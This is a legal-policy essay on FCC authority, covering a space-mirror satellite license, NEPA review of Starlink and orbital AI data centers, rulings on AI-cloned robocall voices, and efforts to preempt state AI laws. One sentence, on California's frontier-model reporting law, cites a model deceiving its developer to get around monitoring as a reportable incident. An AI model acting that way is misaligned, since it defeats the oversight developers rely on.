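In March, before the ruling, the American Astronomical Society responded to Reflect Orbital's argument that the FCC should dismiss any objection unrelated to spectrum. It wrote that if a company wanted a radio license to control a satellite that deliberately produced debris, the FCC wouldn't have to grant it just because the radio signals were harmless. The comparison works against Reflect Orbital's argument, which would have excluded debris too, but less well against the Bureau's, because debris would endanger communications satellites and the light from Reflect Orbital's satellite would not.

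A stronger objection is that the Bureau assessed whether a piece of Earendil-1 might survive reentry and injure someone on the ground, but found in the same order that it had no authority to assess whether the satellite's light might injure people. The only part likely to survive reentry is a titanium propellant tank, and the Bureau's debris review confirmed that the risk of it hitting someone, 1 in 119,400, was within the limit of 1 in 10,000. The Bureau assessed this risk even though a falling tank threatens no radio service.

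The FCC could remove the inconsistency by giving up the casualty limit, which is already the hardest of its debris rules to justify. Or it could decide that its licensing power extends to physical dangers that a licensed station creates, as appeals judges accepted when the FCC refused a radio tower that would endanger aircraft. Eye injuries and blinded pilots would then be matters for the FCC. Damage to astronomical research would still be harder to include because it doesn't physically endanger the public. The Bureau avoided the choice by describing the debris plan as part of its review of "the communications apparatus". That phrase might cover the propellant tank, but it's hard to see why it would then exclude the mirror, which is bolted to the same spacecraft and which the company steers by radio.

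### What has happened since

In August, opponents asked the FCC to reverse the decision. Scripps News' *Environmental groups ask the FCC to withdraw approval for sunlight-on-demand satellite* (2026) described objections about wildlife as well as astronomy. SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval of Reflect Orbital’s Space-Mirror* (2026) reported a request for review by the full Commission, which is required before any lawsuit. The license took effect the day the Bureau released it and remains in effect during the review unless the Commission orders a stay.

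The satellite has not flown. In July the company planned to launch later in 2026 (Wall 2026, *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror*), but by November the launch had moved to 2027 (David 2026, *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space*). The delay has little effect under the company's license, because the two-year term starts only when the satellite is in orbit and the launch deadline is July 2032.

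In October Reflect Orbital bought two launches from Skyroot, an Indian rocket company (Evertiq, *Reflect Orbital purchases two Skyroot Aerospace launches*, 2026). This could narrow American oversight further. The FAA reviews what a rocket carries when it licenses a launch, and after the Bureau's ruling it would be the obvious agency to consider the risk of blinding pilots. But a foreign company launching from its own country normally needs no FAA license. The Commerce Department's proposed certificate for novel missions seems a better fit for a space mirror, and its review would include safety. But the certificate would be voluntary, and its listed grounds for concern do not include effects on astronomy.

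In June the American Astronomical Society had warned the Bureau that if the FCC could not consider the light from one mirror, it presumably could not consider the light from 50,000. An entire science might become unworkable, the society wrote, because no federal agency could take reflected light into account. The Bureau answered that it would judge any later application on its merits. That gives astronomers little reassurance, because a lack of legal authority does not depend on how many satellites a company wants to fly.

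On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's million data-center satellites and again ruled that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Ten months earlier, it had considered SpaceX's work with astronomers before approving 7,500 satellites. The society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and urged the FCC to consider astronomy as long as no other licensing agency can.

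## Environmental review of satellites: two Starlink cases and the 2026 exemption

The FCC now says it has no power over the light a satellite reflects, but for years astronomers could raise the issue under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which can require an agency to study the effects of a license before granting it. Such a study takes time and produces findings that opponents can use later. SpaceX's opponents twice asked the D.C. Circuit to order one for Starlink, the company's satellite internet network, and lost both times. On September 30, 2026, the FCC voted to exempt satellites from NEPA review altogether, and eight weeks later it licensed a million of them.

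### The 1986 exclusion

Under NEPA, an agency whose action will significantly affect the environment writes an environmental impact statement, which can run to thousands of pages. If the agency does not know whether the effects will be significant, it starts with a shorter environmental assessment. It can skip both if the action falls within a categorical exclusion.

The FCC's exclusion dates from 1986 and is unusually broad. Other agencies tend to list the kinds of action they exclude, whereas the FCC treats nearly everything it does as having no significant effect, "individually and cumulatively", and then lists exceptions. Most of the exceptions concern towers and the land beneath them. For example, an applicant has to prepare an assessment for a facility that would be in a wilderness area or might harm an endangered species, damage a historic site or fill in a wetland. Another exception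 covers high-intensity white lights in residential neighborhoods, but a satellite's brightness does not automatically trigger an assessment.

In 1986 the Commission reasoned that the telecommunications industry "does not generally raise environmental concerns". Later experience with towers mostly supports that. Companies filed 6,452 applications to register antenna structures between July 2024 and January 2025, and only 51 needed an environmental assessment, according to the FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), the September 9 draft of the order that the Commission voted on three weeks later. No FCC action has ever required a full environmental impact statement. But the application figures cover only towers, so they don't show whether satellites are equally harmless.

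Despite the exclusion, any interested person could file a written petition alleging that a particular license would have a significant environmental effect. If the FCC bureau handling the application decided that it might, the applicant had to prepare an assessment, and the FCC then decided for itself whether the effect would be significant. The bureau could also order an assessment without a petition.

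Without an exclusion, an agency that doesn't know how serious an effect is has to prepare an assessment to find out. Under the FCC's exclusion, objectors had to persuade the agency that an effect might be significant before it would prepare one, often on subjects that scientists had barely studied.

In 1986 a typical satellite licensee operated a few large spacecraft in geostationary orbit, and these never come back to Earth. Starlink has thousands of satellites in low orbit, where people can see them, and each burns up in the atmosphere after about five years. In November 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FCC had not adequately documented why its exclusion should cover large constellations. It recommended that the FCC review whether licensing them normally has no significant environmental effect and set a schedule for reexamining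 the exclusion. The FCC agreed.

### Viasat's case and the problem of standing

The D.C. Circuit's *Viasat, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) arose from SpaceX's request to fly its first Starlink satellites at about 550 kilometers instead of the more than 1,100 the FCC had licensed. The agency approved the change for roughly half the constellation in 2019 and for the rest in 2021.

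DISH objected that the lower satellites would interfere with its television service, and the court rejected that claim on the merits. Viasat, a satellite internet competitor of Starlink, and an organization called The Balance Group argued that the FCC should have prepared an environmental assessment first. Viasat's *A call for space safety for all* quotes a description of NEPA as requiring an agency "to consider every significant aspect of the environmental impact" of a proposed action.

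Lowering the satellites was an odd change to challenge on environmental grounds, because satellites that fail at the lower altitude fall out of orbit within about five years, while dead satellites above 1,100 kilometers stay up for centuries. But the change also put thousands of satellites into a busier region, and satellites that come down sooner need replacing more often.

The court never weighed any of this, because it first asked whether either party could bring the claim. A challenger under NEPA must show an injury that is actual or imminent, as the Constitution requires for standing. The same injury must also fall within the "zone of interests" that NEPA protects, which in practice means that it must be environmental. Each of Viasat's three alleged injuries failed at least one of these tests.

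Viasat's first alleged injury was that Starlink might cause a collision with one of Viasat's satellites. Only one of them flew close to the constellation, so the company relied on an indirect chain of events. A SpaceX satellite would first have to hit something. The FCC put the chance of that at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 44 over the next century, depending on how many satellites SpaceX launched and how many failed before disposal. The collision would then have to produce fragments large enough to damage another satellite, and by Viasat's own account only 0.5 percent of the debris particles in orbit are that large. Finally, one of those fragments would have to head for Viasat's satellite, go undetected and hit it despite the usual procedures for avoiding collisions. The judges called this theory "much too speculative".

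They were probably right about Viasat's satellite. But the test for standing works badly for debris, which spreads its risk across everyone who uses an orbit. A constellation can create a substantial danger overall even if no single company can show that it is likely to be hit.

The company's second complaint was that crowded orbits would make its own launches more complicated and expensive. The judges did not doubt this, but higher costs are an economic injury. Viasat replied that congestion is a classic environmental problem, and courts have let property owners use NEPA to fight the traffic from a new building nearby. The court said those owners were different because they lived or worked near the traffic, as a Manhattan apartment owner does when objecting to a jail across the street. None of Viasat's officers, employees or customers personally experiences congestion in outer space. The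 last complaint, that the FCC had helped a competitor, was purely economic.

The Balance Group lost because it did not show that it had standing to sue. It said it had spent at least $10,000 on activities related to SpaceX's constellation, but did not say what the money had paid for. Two people swore that they were members but did not describe their role in the group. The court could not tell whether members funded the group or chose its leaders, which matters when an organization sues on its members' behalf. The judges therefore dismissed the environmental claim without deciding whether the FCC had to conduct an environmental review.

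### The International Dark-Sky case

The next challengers avoided these mistakes. In December 2022 the FCC approved, without an environmental assessment, 7,500 of the 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites that SpaceX had requested. The International Dark-Sky Association, now called DarkSky International, appealed, and two of its members gave sworn statements. James Lowenthal, an astronomy professor, described how light pollution affects research, teaching and enjoyment of the night sky. Diana Umpierre said that without an assessment she lacked information she would have used to educate the public about the satellites.

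In *International Dark-Sky Association, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that the association had standing to sue. The court reasoned that stargazers "use" the sky much as hikers use a forest, so satellites that make it less enjoyable injure them. The association had to show only that an environmental study could have changed the FCC's decision, not that it would have. The ruling was important for astronomers because it let them challenge a satellite license in court.

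They then lost on the merits. The question was whether the FCC had reasonably found that the license would have no significant environmental effect, which would leave the 1986 exclusion in place. The association relied on a report about reflected light and pollution from launches and reentries. The FCC relied on two European Space Agency studies of how reentering spacecraft affect the atmosphere. It preferred them because they addressed that subject specifically, while the association's report emphasized how little scientists knew about emissions from constellations. Its other reason was that the report was based on all 29,988 satellites, and the FCC had approved only a quarter of them.

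The court found this explanation adequate. A court reviewing such a finding asks only whether the agency considered the evidence and explained itself reasonably, so it did not decide whether the satellites were harmless. The FCC's second reason was sound for that license but would be harder to use again, because in January 2026 the agency approved another 7,500 second-generation satellites, bringing the total to half the number it had said was too large to be relevant.

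The FCC pointed to steps that would reduce the harm from the satellites' brightness. SpaceX was changing its satellites' hardware and software to make them fainter, working with NASA and the National Science Foundation, and publishing tracking data so that astronomers could avoid the satellites. The new satellites would also fly lower than earlier ones and so spend more of the night in the Earth's shadow. The FCC had added its own license conditions. The association argued that a project needing this much mitigation must have significant effects. The judges disagreed, reasoning that agencies would otherwise leave useful conditions out of their licenses for fear of triggering a study. That concern is sensible, but the ruling allows an agency to avoid a study by predicting that untested measures will work.

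The FCC relied on an FAA environmental review of rocket launches. The association objected that the FAA had reviewed SpaceX's launches, not its satellite license. The court answered that the FCC had used the review only to judge the effects of launches, which the FAA had studied.

### What neither case decided

The Viasat opinion discusses collisions and the Dark-Sky opinion discusses brightness, but neither addresses whether the FCC has authority over those subjects. The challengers wanted the FCC to do more about debris and light, so they had no reason to question its power to act. Neither did SpaceX, which wanted to keep its licenses, or the FCC, which was defending decisions that rested partly on its own debris estimates and brightness conditions. Courts do not normally treat a point as settled when nobody argued it. When the Dark-Sky judges wrote in 2024 that the FCC's approach to mitigation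 was "well within its regulatory discretion", they meant its discretion under its own NEPA rules. They did not decide whether the Communications Act allows a brightness condition.

The FCC won the 2024 case partly because of its brightness conditions, but in 2026 it ruled that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. That ruling gives it a different defense. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that an agency need not study an effect it has no legal power to prevent. If the FCC cannot refuse or limit a license because of reflected light, it can argue that studying the light would serve no purpose. Astronomers therefore lost the license conditions, and their case for requiring a study became weaker.

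### How Congress and the Supreme Court narrowed NEPA

NEPA applies only to "major Federal actions", a phrase Congress left undefined for more than 50 years. In June 2023 Congress limited the term to actions that the agency "determines" are "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". It also excluded several categories, including private projects with little or no federal funding and "extraterritorial activities or decisions", meaning those with effects entirely outside US jurisdiction.

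The Supreme Court then made NEPA cases harder for challengers to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a proposed 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved the line after taking public comment and preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Board should have looked harder at the additional oil drilling and refining the railroad would encourage.

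No justice voted to uphold that ruling. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and how deeply, so long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The Court also held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place from the one under review. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject a railroad because of the oil it would carry. That reasoning closely matches the FCC's current view of reflected light.

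Communications Daily's *Carr Lauds SCOTUS Ruling on Infrastructure Environmental Reviews* (2025) reported that FCC chairman Brendan Carr praised the Court for "eliminating needless environmental hoops". Less than three months later, the FCC proposed new environmental rules in *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2025). It was responding to a petition from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, which mainly wanted relief for cell towers.

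### The September 2026 order

Until the vote on September 30, the FCC applied NEPA to towers and wireless equipment that companies deployed under its spectrum licenses, according to *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments* (Neenan, 2026). The agency now treats most of those deployments as private decisions outside the law, and it does the same for satellites. The day after the vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the conclusion that space operations fall outside NEPA and stressed that the debris rules remain in place, in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* (Neal, 2026).

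The 2026 exemption goes further than the 1986 exclusion. Under the exclusion, NEPA applied to satellite licenses, but the FCC presumed that no study was necessary, and an objector could try to rebut that presumption. If a license is not a major federal action, NEPA does not apply and there is no presumption to rebut. The exemption also makes moot, without answering it, the Government Accountability Office's question about whether the exclusion suits large constellations.

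The September draft gives two independent reasons. The first is that space operations are extraterritorial. SpaceX and other operators had argued that outer space belongs to no country, since the Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to claim it, and that a license to transmit from orbit has its immediate effect in space. TechFreedom added that space is not part of the biosphere. The FCC adopted most of this reasoning. It acknowledged that the United States keeps jurisdiction over the objects it sends into space, but held that this does not make space American territory.

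DarkSky International answered that the satellites' effects reach beyond space, because rockets launch from American soil, satellites burn up in the air above it, and their light reaches people living there. The FCC dismissed the atmospheric claims as vague and speculative. It cited an August 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling on an American bank's support for a gas project in Mozambique. The court found that the project's opponents were unlikely to win under NEPA by pointing to the indirect effects its carbon emissions would have in the United States.

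That precedent works better against the atmospheric claims than against the complaint about light. Carbon dioxide from Mozambique mixes into the whole atmosphere before it affects anyone, but light from a satellite reaches telescopes directly. In 2024 the same court accepted that this light injures American stargazers. An effect that harms people in the United States does not seem to be "entirely" outside it.

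The FCC's treatment of falling debris has a similar weakness. Its rules allow each satellite a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on the ground, and the draft notes that the United States covers only 1.867 percent of the Earth's surface. That makes the domestic risk small but not zero. If a million satellites each just met the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 100 worldwide and about four in the United States, based on its share of the world's population. The real figure would be far lower for satellites that burn up almost completely. Still, the debris rules exist partly to protect people on the ground, including those in the United States.

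The FCC's other reason is probably stronger. It found that it lacks "Federal control and responsibility" over satellites, because it assigns frequencies and sets some technical limits, but the operator decides what to build and how to run it. This reason does not depend on where the light lands, and it fits *Seven County*, where the Court wrote that agencies need not analyze projects "over which they do not exercise regulatory authority".

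Yet the FCC has to reconcile this with its debris rules. To show how little control it has, it wrote that the operator "designs, controls, and executes its own plan for post mission disposal". But under Part 100, an operator may not use its satellites until the FCC has approved that plan, and DISH paid a penalty for missing a target in its plan. The FCC could reply that setting limits on a private project is different from controlling it, and most regulation does set limits without taking control. But a lawyer defending the exemption would have to play down the FCC's control over disposal, and a company challenging the debris rules could quote that argument.

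The FCC kept environmental review for towers tall enough to require registration, generally those over 200 feet. It based this on section 303(q), which gives it express power over towers that endanger aircraft.

A court would have to decide how much deference to give the FCC. *Seven County* supports deference to an agency's choices about the depth of a study, but the Supreme Court distinguished those choices from the interpretation of a statute, which judges decide for themselves under *Loper Bright*. Whether NEPA covers satellite licenses at all, and especially what "entirely" means, looks like a question of interpretation. The FCC has a better claim to deference on the question of federal control, because Congress defined a major federal action as one that the agency "determines" is under substantial federal control. No lawsuit against the order had drawn news coverage by early December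 2026.

The order leaves a gap between agencies. The FCC wrote that launches and reentries belong to the FAA, but FAA licenses cover launches and controlled reentries in which the vehicle survives, not satellites that burn up after their missions. The FAA has also proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws for some commercial space licenses, including for launches. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) judged that this could substantially reduce environmental review. The table compares how the FCC handled each effect when it approved 7,500 Starlink satellites in 2022 with how each is treated after the September vote.

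| Effect | Basis for the 2022 approval | Position since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launches | The FAA's environmental review | Left to the FAA, which has proposed reducing its reviews |
| Satellites burning up | Two European Space Agency studies | No study required |
| Brightness | SpaceX's design changes and the FCC's license conditions | No study required, and outside the FCC's authority |
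| Collisions and debris | The FCC's debris rules | Debris rules still apply, without an environmental study |

### Data centers in orbit

The exemption came as companies were asking for far larger constellations. In January 2026 SpaceX, which soon afterwards acquired the AI company xAI, applied to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers, largely for AI. Satellites in suitable orbits get almost constant sunlight for power and do not draw on an electric grid. Starcloud, a start-up, later applied for up to 88,000 satellites, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, for 51,600.

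These applications make the FCC a licensor of AI computing. A data center on land needs local zoning approval, a grid connection and often permits for backup generators, but the FCC has no authority over the building. A data center in orbit needs no local permits. Its operator needs the FAA's approval to launch and the FCC's license to command the satellites by radio, and only the FCC reviews the constellation as a whole. The FCC's satellite rules cover matters such as interference, debris and foreign ownership, but not what the onboard computers will do or which AI models they will run.

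In July 2026 the environmental law organization Earthjustice, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility petitioned the FCC to study the applications for these plans in a single environmental review. *Environmental politics could reshape the future of orbital data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the plans at more than a million satellites.

A joint review would have addressed a weakness in judging licenses one at a time. The effects of separate constellations on the sky and upper atmosphere add up, but the FCC had already discounted evidence in the Starlink case because it covered more satellites than the license under review. A million satellites is about 133 times the 7,500 that the court considered in 2024. If each lasted five years, roughly 200,000 would burn up every year, or about 550 a day. Satellites are largely aluminum, and they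 leave behind aluminum oxide particles that may speed up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. The two studies that the FCC relied on in 2022 provide little evidence about the effects at that rate.

The same is true of collisions. The estimated risk in Viasat's case was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 44 over a century for a constellation of about 4,400 satellites. If the risk grew in proportion to the number of satellites, a million of them would have between one and five collisions over the same period. This is only a rough indication, because SpaceX's data centers will use different orbits. But the first step in Viasat's chain of events, which the judges thought unlikely, would then be expected.

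The September order removed the legal basis for the review that the groups had requested. On November 25 the FCC approved SpaceX's plan without an environmental review. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026) described the plan as a million satellites by 2040.

On December 7, Pultarova (2026), in *Pollution and collision risks*, reported that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the approval. Under the usual 30-day deadlines, they have until about the end of the month to appeal or ask the FCC to reconsider. DarkSky established standing in 2024, which should help American stargazers get into court. They would then have to defeat both of the FCC's reasons for the exemption, since either is sufficient. Even if they won, NEPA would entitle them only to a study, and the FCC could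 grant the same license again afterward.

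## The FCC and AI: cloned voices and state AI laws

SpaceX needs the FCC's approval to put AI computers in orbit, but a company that runs AI models on the ground needs no license from the agency. To regulate such companies, the FCC needs a provision of the Communications Act that covers what they do. It found one in February 2024, when it ruled that a law on automated phone calls applies to AI-generated voices. In December 2025 President Trump directed the FCC's chairman to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws, though no provision of the Act plainly covers such a standard.

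### Why an AI voice is "artificial"

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which became section 227 of the Communications Act, prohibits calling cellphones and homes using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. It exempts emergency calls, and the FCC can exempt others. The FCC can fine violators, and state attorneys general can sue them. People who receive the calls can also sue, for $500 a call or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

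Congress did not define "artificial". In November 2023 the FCC asked for comments on how the law applies to AI. Its unanimous ruling of February 8, 2024, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), held that AI-generated voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". An appeals court had described an artificial voice in similar terms the year before. Twenty-six state attorneys general supported this reading, and no commenter opposed it.

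The FCC announced in a press release that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, which overstates the ruling. A caller may still use an AI voice with the recipient's consent. The message must identify who is responsible for it, and telemarketers must get written consent and offer a way to opt out.

The ruling matters most for software that holds a conversation, because the FCC rejected in advance the argument that a program able to listen and answer is equivalent to a live agent. It had taken a similar position in 2020 on call centers where a live worker chooses which recorded clips to play.

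The FCC needed far fewer steps here than it does for orbital debris, because the statute describes what the agency wanted to regulate. The ruling also fits the law's purpose. Congress found in 1991 that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", so the FCC did not have to show that AI calls were deceptive.

It is still unclear which voices count as "artificial." Some call centers use software that changes a worker's accent during the call, so a person is speaking but the customer hears a synthetic voice. The FCC's reasoning suggests that the law does not cover this, though the ruling did not address it. People with speech disabilities may also use AI to talk on the phone. According to a law firm's alert, *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*, the FCC proposed later in 2024 to exempt these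 calls.

In the same proposal, the FCC suggested defining an "AI-generated call" and requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, possibly with a special tone. Four consumer groups urged the agency to rely on "the plain language" of the 1991 law instead of writing a new definition, according to Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024). A disclosure rule for voice calls would have reasonable support in the statute, since section 227(d) already requires the FCC to set standards for automated voice messages, including that callers identify themselves.

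### The penalties for the New Hampshire calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* identified Steve Kramer, a Democratic operative who had used voice-cloning technology, as the person responsible. Kramer said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI (Swenson 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The FCC released its ruling 18 days after the calls.

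For comparison, the table includes an older case in which two men sent recorded calls in 2020 falsely warning voters that voting by mail could lead to arrest.

| Target | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer | Federal ban on deceptive caller ID | $6 million FCC fine, September 2024 |
| Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | FCC rules on verifying caller ID | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
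| Kramer | New Hampshire criminal law, including voter suppression | Acquittal by a jury, June 2025 |
| Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, for the 2020 calls | Ban on prerecorded voices without consent | $5.1 million FCC fine, 2023 |

None of these penalties depended on the 2024 ruling. The FCC fined Kramer because the calls displayed someone else's phone number, and it penalized Lingo for vouching for that number without checking it. The consent rule would also have applied without a ruling on AI, because Kramer's team made one recording and played it to thousands of people, as Wohl and Burkman had done.

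The ruling therefore did little to make Kramer's conduct punishable, but it gave state attorneys general and private plaintiffs a clear statement to use against later callers, including those whose software speaks without a recording. Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem* welcomed the ruling and urged every agency to apply its existing laws to AI too, but warned that the ruling would not be enough to protect elections. Section 227 covers phone calls, so it does not apply to a cloned voice in an online video.

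If someone refuses to pay an FCC fine, the Justice Department has to sue to collect it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC in a dispute over fines on AT&T and Verizon, as Karl Bode of Techdirt reported. The companies had argued that the FCC's process denied them a jury trial.

### How far courts must follow the FCC's reading

When the FCC issued the AI ruling, many trial judges would have treated it as binding. The Hobbs Act, which sets the 60-day deadline for challenging FCC rules, gives federal appeals courts exclusive power to decide whether an FCC order is valid. Several appeals courts had concluded that a trial judge in a private lawsuit therefore had to accept the FCC's interpretation, even if it seemed wrong. The Supreme Court took up the issue in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, which the National Consumer Law Center included in its *Top Six TCPA/Robocall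 Developments*.

McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued McKesson, a health care company, over unsolicited faxes, which the 1991 law also restricts. During the case, the FCC decided that the restriction does not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge followed the FCC and broke up the class action, which left McLaughlin with a $6,000 claim over 12 faxes.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for McLaughlin, holding that a district court in a civil enforcement case must interpret the statute for itself, with appropriate respect for the agency's view but without being bound by it. *Loper Bright* had already ended deference when a court reviews an agency's decision directly. *McLaughlin* extended that independence to trial courts considering an FCC interpretation in a lawsuit between other parties.

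A company sued over AI calls can now argue that the FCC misread "artificial", even though nobody challenged the ruling within 60 days. It would probably lose, because most judges would read the word as the FCC did. *McLaughlin* matters more for interpretations that are further from the statute's text. Since the decision, for example, district judges have disagreed over the FCC's view that a text message counts as a call under the do-not-call provisions. *McLaughlin* could also help a satellite operator if the government sued it to collect a debris fine, because the operator could dispute the FCC's authority in district court.

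*McLaughlin* does less to limit the FCC's exemptions, because Congress expressly gave the agency the power to grant them. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to cellphones with prerecorded or AI voices without consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) requested comments four days later.

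The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) described the group's proposed limits. Callers could reach a number at most three times in 30 days and would have to offer an opt-out. The same conditions already apply to such calls to home landlines. The group argued that political speech deserves at least the treatment the FCC gives calls about package deliveries. Commissioner Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, had voted for the 2024 ruling. She said the exemption would bring "chaos and deception so close to Election Day".

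The statute lets the FCC exempt cellphone calls that cost the recipient nothing, subject to conditions that protect privacy, so the agency's power to act on the request is fairly clear. The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exemption for calls collecting government debts because the exemption favored one kind of speech over others. An exemption only for political calls could have the same defect. The request was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterm elections.

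### The order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Section 6 requires the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether the agency should set national reporting and disclosure rules for AI models. Such rules would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws. The order also directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on state laws that affect the truthful output of AI models.

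Carr said the next day that the FCC would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). However, the FCC's 90-day period begins only when the Commerce Department publishes a list of state AI laws it considers onerous, which the order gave the department until March 2026 to do.

Almost a year later, the FCC had apparently not proposed a standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of the year's attempts to override state AI laws, covered the order, a White House proposal for legislation and a draft FTC statement, but no FCC proceeding. The Commission's Republicans could open one without Democratic votes, since they had a 2–1 majority in November. Yildirim (2026), in *Senate Republicans Rush to Confirm Trump’s FCC Nominee*, reported that senators were trying to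 add a third Republican before Democrats take over the Senate in January.

Before the order, at an industry conference in September 2025, Carr said the FCC was exploring whether it could block "heavy handed" state AI laws. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) found that experts doubted its authority to do so. That same month, in an inquiry into state and local barriers to building telephone and broadband networks, the FCC asked whether it should also look at state laws that govern or limit uses of AI. That inquiry is the only formal step the agency is known to have taken on preempting them.

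### Looking for a basis in the Communications Act

The inquiry relied on section 253, which bars state and local laws that prohibit a company from offering telecommunications service, or have that effect, and directs the FCC to preempt them. INCOMPAS, a trade association for communications companies, supported the inquiry and pointed to state limits on the use of AI in "network management, fraud prevention, or permitting automation". That argument is plausible for a few laws. If a state barred phone companies from using AI to detect fraudulent calls, the FCC could reasonably ask whether the ban kept anyone from providing service.

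Most state AI laws are nothing like this. In a December 2025 letter to the FCC, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, described laws on subjects such as rents set by AI, new kinds of consumer scams and the right to opt out of important automated decisions. They said none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, the law firm Duane Morris reported in *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. They added that section 253 could apply to decisions made by software only if the FCC were ready to "regulate the entire economy", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

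Section 253 also protects only telecommunications services. The Sixth Circuit classified broadband as an information service in 2025, so a state law that burdened only internet access might fall outside the section. More importantly, the section lets the FCC preempt state laws but not write a reporting standard to replace them. INCOMPAS called the FCC's approach "targeted" because it "does not regulate AI models writ large". The group's support for the inquiry therefore lends little support to the executive order, which concerns a standard for AI models in general.

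The FCC would need another basis for that, most likely its ancillary authority. For example, a 2025 California law requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Suppose the FCC wrote its own reporting rule for the same companies and declared that it displaced California's.

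The FCC would first have to show that it was regulating communication by wire or radio. A chatbot's answers travel to its users by wire, and the Act's definition of an information service includes a capability for "generating" information, which fits a chatbot fairly well. But California's law also covers incidents inside the company that involve no message to a customer, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The D.C. Circuit rejected the broadcast flag because it regulated what television sets did after a transmission was over, and the same objection would apply to much of what a developer has to report. It would apply even more strongly to a model that people download and run on their own computers.

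Next, the FCC would have to connect its rule to a specific duty in the Act. Its duties concern telephone service, radio and cable, and none obviously depends on how AI developers report accidents. It could try section 706 of the 1996 law, on encouraging broadband, by arguing that strict state laws would slow AI, which would weaken demand for broadband and lead companies to build fewer networks. Each step is a prediction, and the FCC itself concluded in 2017, with Carr's vote, that section 706 gives it no regulatory power. A year earlier, the Sixth Circuit had refused to let it use the section to preempt Tennessee and North Carolina laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks.

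The language that best supports the order is in section 230, where Congress stated a policy of keeping the internet's market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". That policy would count against a federal reporting standard as much as a state one, and the D.C. Circuit held in the Comcast case that a statement of policy is not a duty.

Section 227 gives the FCC its clearest power over AI, but it would not help the agency displace these laws, because Congress preserved stricter state rules on artificial and prerecorded voice messages sent within a state. Even for cloned voices, the FCC lacks the kind of preemptive power envisioned in the order for AI models.

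A national AI standard from the FCC would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The doctrine fits here much better than it does for orbital debris, because the FCC has no history of regulating AI developers and the industry is enormous. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Failed bills are usually weak evidence of what an older statute means, but when the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's power-plant rule in 2022, it counted Congress's refusal to adopt a similar program against the agency.

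### Whether an agency can preempt what it cannot regulate

A federal agency doesn't always need express power to preempt state or local law. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the FCC could override city standards for cable signal quality because it was acting within its authority over cable. But the agency must have authority over the subject. The D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's ban on state net neutrality laws in 2019 because the agency lacked that authority. For much the same reason, the Ninth Circuit has since upheld California's net neutrality law, and the Second Circuit has upheld New York's caps on broadband prices for low-income customers.

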